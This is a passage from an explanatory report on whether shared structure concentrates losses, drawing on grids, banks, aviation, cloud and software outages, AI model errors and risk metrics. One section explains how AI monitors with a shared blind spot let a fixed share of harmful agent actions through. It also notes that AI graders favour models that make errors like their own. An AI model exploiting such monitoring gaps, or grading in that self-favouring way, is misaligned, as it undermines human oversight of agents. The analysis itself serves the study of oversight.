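| 7.5% | 230 nodes | about 500 |
| 3.7% | 332 nodes | about 1,000 |
| 1.8% | 656 nodes | above 1,600 |
| 0.9% | 1,895 nodes | above 1,600 |

The figure of 1,895 is an extrapolation, since the largest simulated grid had 1,600 nodes. The press release *Is the Power Grid too Big?* (AIP Publishing, 2014) instead quotes Newman as putting the optimum at 500 to 700 nodes, and *Time to Rightsize the Grid?* (Fairley, 2014) quotes him as saying 700 to 1,000. No single number is a reliable summary, because the best size varies eightfold across the table.

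The western American grid has more than 16,000 nodes, but that doesn't mean it is too large. Carreras told Fairley that a node in the model doesn't necessarily correspond to one in a real grid, and that the study can't justify breaking up the North American grids. Newman added that the simulated networks were much more uniform than real ones.

The result also depends on how cost grows with blackout size. At the 3.7% setting, the single grid had fewer blackouts of about the same average size, so it lost less power overall. If cost were proportional to the power lost, as Hines and colleagues assumed, the single grid would be better at every size in the comparison. Smaller grids are therefore preferable only if costs rise considerably faster than blackout size, or if people are averse to concentrated losses.

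### Banks that share losses

Banks that lend to each other also share risks. In the network models of production, where effects are proportional to shocks, a ring of sectors is as stable as a fully linked network. Debt is different because a bank repays its loans in full until it runs out of money. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that this repayment pattern can make the same network very safe against small shocks and very fragile against large ones.

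In their model, n equal banks owe each other money. They must first pay *senior creditors*, such as depositors and workers, which leaves each bank with some spare cash. One bank then suffers a loss. The critical loss is

n × spare cash per bank

Suppose ten banks each have 1 unit of spare cash and large debts to one another, so the critical loss is 10. If one bank loses 7.5, it can cover 1 and fails to repay the other 6.5. If each bank owes the other nine equally, each of those nine loses about 0.72, which its spare cash can cover. In a ring, where each bank owes only the next, the whole 6.5 falls on the next bank. It covers 1 and passes on 5.5, and so on until seven banks have failed.

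The table gives the number of failed banks, including the first to fail. It also shows what happens if the banks form two groups of five, with links only within each group.

| Network | Loss of 3.5 | Loss of 7.5 | Loss of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten banks linked | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Ring | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Linking the two groups saves four banks when the loss is 7.5 but brings down five more when it is 15. Linking them therefore reduces the expected number of failures only if the medium loss is more than 1.25 times as common as the large one. Someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes would require a higher ratio.

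Keeping the groups apart protects banks partly at the expense of depositors and other senior creditors, a cost that a regulator who counted only failed banks would miss. When all ten banks are linked, their spare cash covers 10 of the loss of 15, and the first bank's senior creditors bear the other 5. When the banks are split into two groups, spare cash covers only 5 and the senior creditors bear 10.

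*Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) notes that Gai and Kapadia found a similar pattern with a different model in 2010. The result is therefore less likely to come from the peculiarities of one model. But real banks differ in size, and several may suffer losses at once, so the exact threshold in the model is of little use to a regulator.

### The case for acting on every small failure

Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations*, which do hazardous work with very few serious accidents, hold that attention to small failures prevents large ones. They look at what people do to stop errors from combining, whereas Perrow saw some accidents as unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems.

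Preventing small failures can make large ones rarer. If a disaster requires three independent faults at once, halving the frequency of each fault makes the disaster one-eighth as frequent. Small failures also show people where a system is weak while the damage is still minor. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* calls aircraft maintenance the "classic example" of this. Mechanics report defects so that manufacturers and airlines can correct them before they cause an accident.

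Psych Safety's *The Field Guide* summarises an influential 1999 account by Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, who identified five habits of such organisations. Staff treat every lapse or near miss as evidence about the health of the whole system. They distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to everyday operations, and prepare to recover from errors they failed to prevent. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank.

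These researchers address the worry about lost warnings by wanting staff to study near misses when there are no failures to learn from. They regard a long run of success as dangerous because it makes people complacent. They also don't advise suppressing a symptom while leaving its cause in place, which is how small failures turn into large ones in the forest example.

The argument has weaknesses. The calculation assumes that the three faults are independent. If one common cause produced all three, halving their frequency would help much less. Researchers have also tended to study organisations that already had excellent records. Without comparing them with similar organisations that had accidents, we can't tell whether the habits produced those records. *High reliability organizations* (2019) treats as an open question whether any such practices consistently reduce accidents, or whether the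 ideal is "more chimera than reality". Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the conclusions of this research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

### Evidence from aviation and nuclear power

Flying has become much safer over decades in which the industry investigated small failures. According to MIT News, a passenger's risk of being killed on a flight was 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Good News for Airlines and Boeing as Flying Gets Safer* (2024) puts the risk for 2018–22 at 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. Low traffic during the pandemic could affect the latest figure, but the figure fits a longer trend of the risk halving every decade.

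We would not expect such a long decline if preventing small failures always made large ones more likely. But better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so we can't credit all of it to learning from small failures. We also can't learn much about cascades from aviation, because a plane that crashes doesn't put extra load on other planes.

Comparisons between airlines are harder to interpret. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared large US airlines between 1990 and early 1996. Airlines with more non-fatal incidents and accidents had a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents. Similarly, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major US airlines doubled between the early 1970s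 and the mid-1980s, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

The correlations are too weak to show that small failures protect against large ones, though they seem to suggest it. The comparison probably covered fewer than 20 airlines, and even with 20, a correlation between −0.44 and 0.44 could easily be due to chance. Fatal accidents were also so rare that the results depended mostly on luck. USAir's passengers were about five times as likely to die as other large airlines' passengers in 1987–96, but about a fifth as likely in the previous decade.

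The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report incidents. An airline that encourages its crews to report every mistake may record more incidents while becoming safer. The figures therefore don't support ranking airlines by their minor incidents, but they are compatible with the view that investigating those incidents saves lives.

The evidence from nuclear power is mixed too. Estimates based on near misses at US reactors suggest that operators learned from small failures, but the worldwide count of core melts doesn't clearly show this. There have been so few melts that even a substantial improvement would be hard to detect.

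For power grids, the evidence that preventing small failures makes large ones more likely comes mainly from simulations. The examples that Ren and colleagues cite show that companies sometimes use up a safety margin, but not that large blackouts became more frequent as a result. The evidence from real grids is therefore too weak to justify leaving small faults uncorrected.

### Measures that could reduce both kinds of loss

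Some measures avoid the trade-off because they limit how far a failure spreads while keeping the benefits of a connection. The best example is direct-current lines between regions, which let the regions trade power without keeping their alternating currents in step and let operators control how much power flows through the lines. Carreras and colleagues suggested in their study of grid size that loosely linked regions might combine the advantages of large and small grids.

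*The effect of HVDC lines in power-grids via Kuramoto modelling* (2025) cites a recent study that applied OPA to the European grid and found that dividing it into regions joined by direct-current lines reduced the risk of large cascades at a favourable cost. *Contingency Identification of Cascading Failures in Power Transmission Networks* (2019) attributes Québec's escape from the 2003 North American blackout to its direct-current connection with the US grid. But we can't infer from this one case how often such links would work, and the links can't stop faults within a region from causing that region to collapse.

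Larger reserves can also help with both small and large shocks. If each of the ten linked banks had 2 units of spare cash instead of 1, only the first bank would fail at any of the three losses in the table. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that increasing all debts between banks in the same proportion makes any network in their model more fragile, so smaller debts should help too. Both measures have drawbacks, since banks earn less on spare cash and have good reasons to lend to each other.

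A new safety margin helps only if grid companies don't use it up in routine trade. Regulators could forbid that use or require companies to replace whatever they use. Operators who suppress small outages could still investigate each fault and strengthen the weak equipment without waiting for a blackout to prompt the repair.

### A natural experiment

Grid operators in different places sometimes adopt the same safety measure in different years. Researchers could compare early adopters' grids with similar grids where the measure wasn't yet in place, recording how heavily lines were loaded and how many small and large outages occurred. If operators use up their safety margins, small outages should fall at first, line loading should gradually rise again, and large outages should then become at least as frequent as before. If acting on small failures works as high-reliability researchers expect,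 both kinds of outage should fall and stay low.

Line loading would provide the earliest evidence. If margins were still wide after ten years of growing demand, it would be hard to argue that the grid had used them up. The frequency of large outages takes longer to measure, but cascades of ten or more stages are common enough to count. A utility like the one Dobson studied has about 24 per decade. If a measure raised that to 36, the difference between a utility that adopted it and one that didn't would be 12, with a standard deviation of about 8, so it could easily be due to chance. With ten utilities in each group, the difference would be 120, with a standard deviation of about 24, which would be very hard to explain by chance. Storms that affect several utilities at once would make the comparison less precise.

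To study links between grids, researchers could collect every known cascade that reached a border between regions and compare how often cascades crossed direct-current and alternating-current connections. They would have to account for alternating-current lines that disconnect in time to stop a cascade, as the lines between Spain and France did in 2025. They could also compare blackout sizes before and after a country joined a larger grid, as Turkey did when it connected to Europe's. If large blackouts became more frequent in newly joined grids but not in similar grids that stayed separate, the simulations of grid size would finally be supported by data from real grids.

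## Do shared software, cloud services and AI models make failures coincide?

Two companies on different continents that have never dealt with each other can lose their computers in the same minute because both run the same security program. Links like this between computers are harder to see than the power lines that join two grids, which anyone can find on a map.

The world's computers look like system A because millions of owners buy, run and repair them separately. Three kinds of sharing can make them behave more like system B. A software maker can send one update to millions of machines within minutes. Thousands of online services can depend on one *cloud region*, a group of data centres that a provider runs in one area. Many operators can base their decisions on the same AI model.

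### One update on millions of machines

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the file made Falcon try to read a 21st value from a list of only 20. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, reading past the end of the list crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, fewer than 1% of all Windows computers.

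This was purely a common-cause failure, since no computer made another one crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed each time they restarted, so they couldn't download the correction. Staff had to delete the file from those machines by hand, which took days. Whether the failure was system-wide depends on what we count as the system. Most Windows computers kept working, but some companies had installed Falcon on nearly everything they owned. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

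Cloudflare, which relays web traffic for about a fifth of all websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. By its own account, a change to a database doubled the size of a file used to recognise automated visitors. The larger file went to machines throughout its network, where it exceeded a size limit in the program that reads it and made that program crash. Cloudflare ran the machines itself and could replace the file centrally, so most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

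Both companies could have sent the file to a few machines first and waited. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. But these files change often because attackers keep changing their methods, and customers waiting for an update are unprotected against the new methods. Sending updates in stages also catches only faults that appear quickly.

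### One cloud region behind many services

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs its oldest region in northern Virginia. Many of the services there, including some of Amazon's own, keep their data in a database called DynamoDB. Amazon attributes the outage of 20 October 2025 to the automatic system that maintains the database's internet address. Amazon ran three copies of the updating program as a safeguard. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address.

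Everything else depended on this one database, which was working again within three hours. But by then the failure had spread to the system that assigns customers' work to physical servers. Its backlog was so large that attempts to clear it kept timing out, and customers couldn't start new virtual servers normally until about 14 hours after the first fault. *When One Glitch Grounds Everything* (Banik, 2026) counts 113 affected AWS services and gives the duration as about three hours, which matches the database outage but leaves out the slower recovery that followed.

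Nine days later, Microsoft's Azure cloud had an outage of about eight hours. Again, a change spread quickly through a shared service. This time a faulty configuration change disabled Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic to many of Microsoft's and its customers' systems.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, pass through a set of gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows fix on these servers, and they ran normally for more than three months. But Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that the fix could make a server with many processor cores freeze under heavy load. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because its test machines had fewer cores.

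The servers were under unusual pressure on 12 November. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three causes: planned maintenance that reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from the Teams messaging service to the same gateways, and the daily peak in North America. Microsoft regards this combination as normal and says it would have been harmless without the defect. As servers froze, automatic systems sent their traffic to those that still worked, which then froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

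The arithmetic is similar to that in the model by Tessone and colleagues, where neighbours take on a failed element's load. Nearly 14% of capacity was already out of use, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more than usual. With 80% of servers down, the rest would have faced five times their usual load if everyone had kept trying to connect.

The outage combined all three routes to a system-wide failure. The defect was a common cause, the redirected traffic produced a cascade, and Exchange Online had no way around the gateway. Barriers that should have kept the failure within one region also failed. Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as engineers restarted it, and the usual tools for undoing changes were little use against a months-old change. The disruption reached 74 countries, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365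 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026).

Releasing the fix in stages would probably not have helped, because it worked everywhere for three months. A test at peak load on the newest servers might have exposed the defect.

### The nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026

The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures across the country. Its contractor L3Harris was replacing old copper telephone lines with fibre. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA leader to face Congress* that soon after technicians switched on a newly installed router in Arkansas, it sent thousands of connection attempts and overloaded older parts of the network. Seventeen of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights had intermittent trouble with radar and communications.

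The FAA's network was an element that nearly every centre needed. The flood of messages was a common cause that disabled both its main and backup lines, so the backups gave little protection. The burst pipe in Rome in 2004 had a similar effect. The FAA failure may also have been a cascade, if the overloaded routers sent out floods of their own.

Accounts of the first fault differ. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) says a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre made the problem worse. The head of the FAA told Congress that the contractor's new router was on a flawed fibre line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*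 (2026) reports that the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed L3Harris and that his department asked its inspector general to investigate. L3Harris, the head of the FAA and Duffy all have an interest in where the blame falls, so the inspector general's findings should carry more weight.

L3Harris also says it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, and that the programme was more than 70% finished. But that record doesn't rule out a large risk from the remaining upgrades. If, for example, it had completed 3,000 upgrades and had 1,200 left, the 3,000 successes couldn't rule out a 1 in 1,000 chance that any single upgrade stops the whole network. At that rate, the chance of at least one such failure in the remaining 1,200 would be about 70%.

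The table compares five of the outages. The loss estimates for CrowdStrike and AWS come from Parametrix and CyberCube, which model such losses for insurers. The times for Microsoft 365 are from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), and the flight cancellation figures are from EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

| Outage | Type of failure | Duration | Estimated loss or scale |
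|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Common cause | Days, for many machines | $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft |
| AWS, October 2025 | One indispensable element, then a cascade | 3 hours for the database, about 14 for new servers | $38 million to $581 million in insured losses |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Common cause | About 3 hours for most traffic, 6 in all | Up to a fifth of websites |
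| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Common cause, cascade and one indispensable element | Just under 24 hours | Users in 74 countries |
| FAA, November 2026 | One indispensable element, with a common cause disabling its backups | Just under 5 hours | 12,462 flights cancelled that day, some for other reasons |

The dollar figures aren't comparable, because Parametrix estimated direct losses while CyberCube estimated only the part insurers would pay. The AWS range also shows how uncertain such estimates are, since its high end is about 15 times its low end.

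### Seven outages in six days

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists other organisations that had outages that week: United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, then Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that AI hadn't caused its outage.

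Clusters also happen by chance. If ten outages as serious as Microsoft's or the FAA's happened on random dates each year, two would fall on the same or consecutive days in about 30% of years. Seven outages in six days are harder to attribute to chance, but that count is also less reliable. After two large failures, journalists look for more, and minor problems such as trouble signing in to a hotel website get national coverage.

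One indirect link is plausible. In October, researchers using AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems hadn't restarted properly after being patched and that this was what had happened at the NSA. A flaw in widely used software can therefore cause outages at many organisations in the same weeks, even if no attacker exploits it, because they all patch their systems at once.

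To show a shared cause, investigators would have to find the same component, supplier or correction in several of the failures, because the dates alone aren't enough. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, accepts that the failures were coincidences but sees a common weakness. In *We Get the Infrastructure We Pay For* (2026), he argues that companies cut spare capacity to raise short-term profits, which leaves brittle systems with single points of failure. Private profit can't be the whole explanation, though, since the FAA and the NSA are public bodies.

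### When different AI models make the same mistakes

AI can fail for many operators at once in two ways, which a study by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen calls concentration risk and correlation risk. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) summarises the study. Concentration risk comes from depending on the same supplier. This dependence may be hidden, because two AI products from different companies can run on the same model or cloud. Correlation risk comes from systems that keep running but make similar bad decisions because they learned from similar data. The study drew on interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists and didn't measure how often either kind of failure happens or what it costs.

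A model's bad decisions can go unnoticed for longer than an outage. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this *silent degradation* and gives the example of a bank's model for scoring loan applications. If the bank starts to attract a new kind of customer, the scores can become steadily less accurate while the model still answers every request on time. Monitoring that checks only whether the service responds would miss this. If the supplier changed the model, scores could worsen unnoticed at every bank that uses it.

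In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 language models made the same errors on two public test collections and a task that involved screening job applications. On one of the test collections, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

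Goel and colleagues (2025) reported the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that a model grading other models' answers tends to give higher scores to models that make mistakes like its own.

Part of this agreement may be harmless. Some test questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, and some have errors in the official answers. A very accurate model makes few real errors, so a larger share of its apparent errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong, and every good model would agree on those. The studies also covered only models from 2025 or earlier, and they measured test answers rather than losses. They show that buying from several suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors, but they don't give a correlation that an insurer could use.

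Shared errors can concentrate harm on particular people even if the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject one suitable applicant in 100,000. If they all use a model that makes the same decision about a given applicant each time, all five reject one in ten.

### Adding more monitors of the same kind

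Operators often use one AI system to check another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines this practice in a mathematical model of AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as making payments. It shows that when many agents use the same underlying AI model, a fault in that model affects all of them, as in system B, so adding agents doesn't reduce the risk.

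They prove a similar result for detection, that monitors with the same blind spots have a minimum error rate that adding more monitors cannot reduce. For example, if each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, and a fifth of those misses come from a blind spot that all the monitors share, then 2% of harmful actions will get past every monitor, however many there are.

| Number of monitors | Harmful actions that all miss, if errors are independent | Harmful actions that all miss, with the shared blind spot |
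|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | practically zero | 2.0% |

The second monitor is still well worth having, but monitors after the third add almost nothing. To get below 2%, the operator would need a monitor that makes different mistakes, such as a person, a fixed rule or a model trained on different data. Kim and colleagues' test results suggest that a rival company's best model might not be different enough.

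Nagaraj and Lee describe two further dangers. If agents copy one another more under stress, their failures become correlated even when nothing they share has broken. Attackers also have more to gain from targeting a model that many people use. An attack that costs $1 million and earns $10,000 from each user loses money against 50 users but makes a profit against 500, if the same attack works on all of them.

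These results come from a model, and Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative. Nobody has yet estimated the size of the shared blind spot for agents that banks use. Nagaraj and Lee's strongest conclusion, that no monitoring can reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster, also depends on the assumption that a check can't stop an irreversible action in time. That assumption could be false for large payments if a bank held them for an hour before releasing them. It is more realistic for trades that take effect in milliseconds.

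### AI in critical infrastructure

Power companies, transport operators and telecommunications networks increasingly use AI in their main operations. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that these organizations are adopting AI faster than they are learning to protect themselves against its failures. The paper compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with. A faulty control system at a utility could cut off power or water, a more serious failure than the needless fraud alert a bank's faulty model might send a customer.

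According to the paper, AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps to run the power grid, while the data centres that run the AI need electricity, water and telecommunications. The paper also argues that as AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. It calls for safeguards now, because choices made early will be difficult and expensive to reverse.

Mutual dependence could lead to the kind of abrupt collapse seen in the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, but that model leaves out backups. A data centre with its own generators can keep running through a short blackout, and a grid can survive the loss of its AI if engineers can still operate it by hand. Korkali and colleagues found that, with such protections, links between networks can even make a grid safer.

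The loss of staff therefore seems the more serious point. Suppose an AI system that balances a regional grid fails for a day once in ten years. If engineers can take over within minutes, customers may not notice. If the company has dismissed those engineers, or they haven't practised for years, the same failure could black out the region, and the AI has become like the part in system B. A utility can test this by switching the AI off for an afternoon when demand is low and seeing whether its staff can cope.

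### The case for large shared providers

A shared provider can still be the better choice if it fails rarely enough. Suppose 1,000 companies run their own mail servers, and each server is down for ten hours a year, at different times. They all move to one provider, which has an hour of minor faults a year and a 24-hour outage once every ten years. The average company now loses 3.4 hours a year instead of ten, but the worst day is far worse because all 1,000 companies lose mail at once.

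An hour without mail may cost more when everyone loses it at once, because people can't reach their suppliers, customers or repair staff either. In this example, the move raises the expected loss only if an hour of the shared outage costs more than 3.75 times as much as an hour of an ordinary one. Someone who is averse to catastrophes would refuse the move at a lower multiple.

Large providers can also fix a flaw for all their customers at once. If 1,000 companies each take 30 days to install a security fix, they are exposed for 30,000 company-days. A provider that installs it for all of them in a day reduces this to 1,000. But an attacker who exploits the flaw before then can reach all 1,000 companies during that day.

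Diversity among providers reduces the expected loss if each company can switch between them, but not if companies are simply split among them. Suppose each provider has a 1% chance a year of a day-long outage. If half the companies use one provider and half use another, every company still has a 1% chance of losing a day, so the expected loss stays the same. Total failures become much rarer, but partial ones become about twice as common as total ones were before. If instead every company keeps both providers and can switch between them, it loses the day only when both fail, which has a 0.01% chance if their failures are independent. If a tenth of each provider's failures come from a hidden component they share, the chance rises to about 0.11%, which is still only a ninth of the original risk.

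But a second provider is expensive. A company that would lose €1 million in a day-long outage saves an average of about €8,900 a year by adding a backup that shares that component. If the backup costs €50,000 a year, it makes financial sense for the company to do without it. But that calculation leaves out the harm to its customers, and the extra harm when thousands of other companies that made the same choice fail at the same time. This gives some support to Schneier's argument that the market buys too little spare capacity, although it doesn't show how much more would be enough.

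### Incident data that could settle the question

Lists of famous outages leave out small failures, so they can't show whether concentration raises or lowers the total loss. Millions of people notice when a large provider fails, and the company publishes a report, but hardly anyone outside a small firm hears about it when the firm's mail server stops. Blackout records that leave out local power cuts have the same problem.

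A useful study would follow several thousand organisations that move to a shared provider in different years, and similar ones that keep their own systems. For each disruption, the study would record how long it lasted, how many people lost the service, what it cost, and which supplier and component failed. If concentration lowers the total loss, the organisations that moved should lose less over the whole period, even with every shared outage counted at its full cost. The records should also show whether an hour of outage costs more when many other organisations are down, and by what multiple. In the mail example, the decision depends on whether that multiple is above or below 3.75.

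For estimating how often major outages happen, the number of providers would matter more than the number of customers. A thousand customers of one provider experience the same major outage, so they supply only one observation. A study that followed 20 separate providers for ten years would cover 200 provider-years. If each provider had a major outage once in ten years on average, the study would record about 20, give or take four or five, which is enough for a rough estimate of their frequency. It would provide much less evidence about a failure worse than any of the 20. If several providers shared a component, there would be fewer independent observations.

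For AI, the records would have to include wrong decisions as well as outages. Operators could run the same few hundred cases with known answers through their systems every week. A sudden drop in accuracy at many operators on the same day would point to a change in a shared model. If errors coincided even among operators whose models came from different suppliers, the correlations researchers have found in tests would also exist in practice, and analysts could begin to estimate their cost.

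## How infrastructure risk models and rules treat the two kinds of loss

Even with good records of failures, analysts must choose a measure to summarise them, and the choice can change which of two systems looks safer. Banks and insurers often use value at risk. At the 99% level, this is the smallest amount that a year's loss has no more than a 1% chance of exceeding. Another measure, the 99% expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. The table applies these measures to systems A and B, and to the version of A in which a rare fault can hit every element.

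| Measure | A, independent | A, rare fault that hits all | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 99% value at risk | about 124 | about 123 | 0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | about 127 | about 225 | 10,000 |
| Chance per year of losing 1,000 or more | practically zero | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

B seems to carry no risk when measured by value at risk, because its shared part works in 99% of years and the measure doesn't depend on what happens in the other 1%. If the part's chance of failure were 1.1% instead of 1%, B's value at risk would rise from 0 to 10,000.

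Expected shortfall ranks A and B sensibly but is less informative about the middle column. It is hard to infer a possible loss of 10,000 from a figure of 225, because that figure averages one catastrophic year with 99 merely bad ones. The last row shows the danger most directly, but someone has to choose the threshold of 1,000, and a system with a 1% chance of losing a million units would score the same as B.

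Value at risk can also make pooling look harmful. Two unrelated systems like B each have a value at risk of zero, but there is a 1.99% chance that at least one fails, so the pair has a value at risk of 10,000. The pair's expected shortfall is about 10,100, roughly half the sum of the two systems' separate expected shortfalls.

### Bank capital rules

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided to replace value at risk with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level as its measure of *market risk*, the danger that assets a bank trades will lose value. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) criticised value at risk for missing "tail risk" and giving banks an incentive to take it on. For system A, the expected shortfall is about 124, the same as the 99% value at risk, so the change makes almost no difference when losses are independent. For system B, the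 figure rises from 0 to 4,000.

The new rules also limit how much a bank can reduce its capital through diversification, because assets that normally move separately can fall together in a crisis. Banks have to base their calculations on a period of severe market stress. The Basel Committee (2016) estimated that the whole package would raise the median bank's capital requirement for market risk by about 22%.

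The standard was due to take effect in 2019, but a revised version replaced it and several countries postponed it. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, published in June 2026, set 1 January 2027 as the starting date in the EU, with a multiplier that offsets increases in capital for three years. The European Parliament and Council could still object when it was published. In Britain the new rules are due on 1 January 2028, according to Central Banking's *BoE delays implementing new market risk framework until 2028*.

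Expected shortfall suits banks better than power grids, and some blackout researchers advise against using it for grids. A bank can estimate it from thousands of daily price changes, while a grid may have had only a few large blackouts.

### Systems that can tip into collapse

Ordinary fault trees can't represent infrastructure whose elements can weaken each other in a loop. Such a system may have two stable states, one normal and one collapsed. Marbukh (2022) argues in *Towards Reliability/Security Risk Metrics for Large-Scale Networked Infrastructures* that the risk measure should then include the chance of tipping from one state to the other during the system's working life.

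Suppose a network runs for an average of 1,000 years before it collapses. The chance of collapse is about 0.5% over five years and 2% over 20 years. Because only the second figure exceeds 1%, the 99% value at risk covers only ordinary losses over five years but includes the full cost of a collapse over 20. Two analysts could report very different figures for the same network because they chose different periods.

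Marbukh describes the work as unfinished. The model replaces the interactions between individual elements with an average, and nobody has yet used it to estimate how long a real grid's normal state lasts.

### Reliability indices that leave out the worst days

Electricity regulators mostly judge local networks by *SAIDI*, the average number of minutes per year that a customer is without power, and *SAIFI*, the average number of interruptions. Utilities commonly report both without "major event days". The engineering association IEEE (2004) published the usual method for identifying these days. The utility takes the logarithm of each day's SAIDI over five years and calculates the mean α and standard deviation β. In the following year, any day above this threshold counts as a major event day:

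e^(α + 2.5β)

If the average customer is without power for 0.2 minutes on a typical day and β is 1.5, the threshold is about 8.5 minutes. If the logarithms of the daily outage minutes follow a bell curve, the utility will exclude two or three days a year.

Excluding these days is reasonable because one hurricane can hide years of gradual improvement or decline in routine maintenance. IEEE also tells utilities to analyse and report the excluded days separately. However, a regulator who sets targets only for the remaining days rewards a utility for preventing dispersed losses but not for preventing a collapse. On those targets, a utility like system B would report a nearly perfect record even in the year its whole network failed.

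The threshold also depends on each utility's outage history. If outages became more erratic and β rose from 1.5 to 2, the threshold in the example would rise to about 30 minutes. A day with 20 minutes of outage per customer would then count as routine instead of as a major event.

Puerto Rico shows that the two indices respond differently to large events. Major events in 2025 caused 23 hours of interruptions for customers there, on top of the 36 routine hours, according to EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026). These events raised the number of interruptions per customer only from almost 16 to about 17, because SAIFI counts a ten-minute outage and a two-day outage equally.

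The method remains in use, and slides from NARUC, the association of US utility regulators, refer to a 2022 edition of the guide. Changing the formula may not help much. *Evaluating the Performance of the IEEE Standard 1366 Method* tested alternatives on data from many utilities, and none made the index steadier for every utility. Publishing the figures with and without major events side by side, with a target for each, would be more useful.

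### Surviving the loss of one component

Under the N-1 criterion, engineers remove each component in turn from a model of the grid and check that the rest keeps working. The result doesn't depend on how likely each component is to break, so System B fails the test whether its shared part breaks every year or once in a million years. This makes the rule a good defence against dependence on a single element, including one that has never failed.

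It is a weaker defence against common causes. System B would pass with a second copy of its shared part, even if a single cause could disable both copies.

Testing every combination of failures isn't practical, because a grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. North American planning standards therefore add tests of selected double failures, such as the loss of two circuits on the same tower. Planners must also study some more extreme events and consider remedies if a simulation shows a cascade, but the standards don't require them to build those remedies. European grid operators also have to follow the N-1 rule.

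### Resilience measures

Regulators have begun to use the word *resilience* for what reliability indices leave out. FERC, the US energy regulator, proposed defining it as the "ability to withstand and reduce the magnitude and/or duration of disruptive events". IEEE (2024) quotes this definition in slides about a planned guide for local distribution networks. The guide focuses on extreme weather and other natural events. It excludes the high-voltage grid, cyber and physical attacks, and operational events, so it would not cover a cascade like the one in Iberia or a faulty software update.

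Ahmad and Dobson designed SALEDI, an index based on the logarithms of large losses, to complement the usual SAIDI figure, which covers the smaller events. A utility that published both would show each kind of loss, but the two figures would not add up to the total.

Thirteen US states, including the four largest, require utilities to have resilience plans, according to slides published by the CPUC, California's utility regulator. Florida's plans deal with storms, and California's deal with wildfires and climate change. Plans built around specific hazards can fund sensible protection, such as stronger poles, but are less likely to reveal a shared control system that could fail on a calm day.

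### Limits on accidents that kill many people

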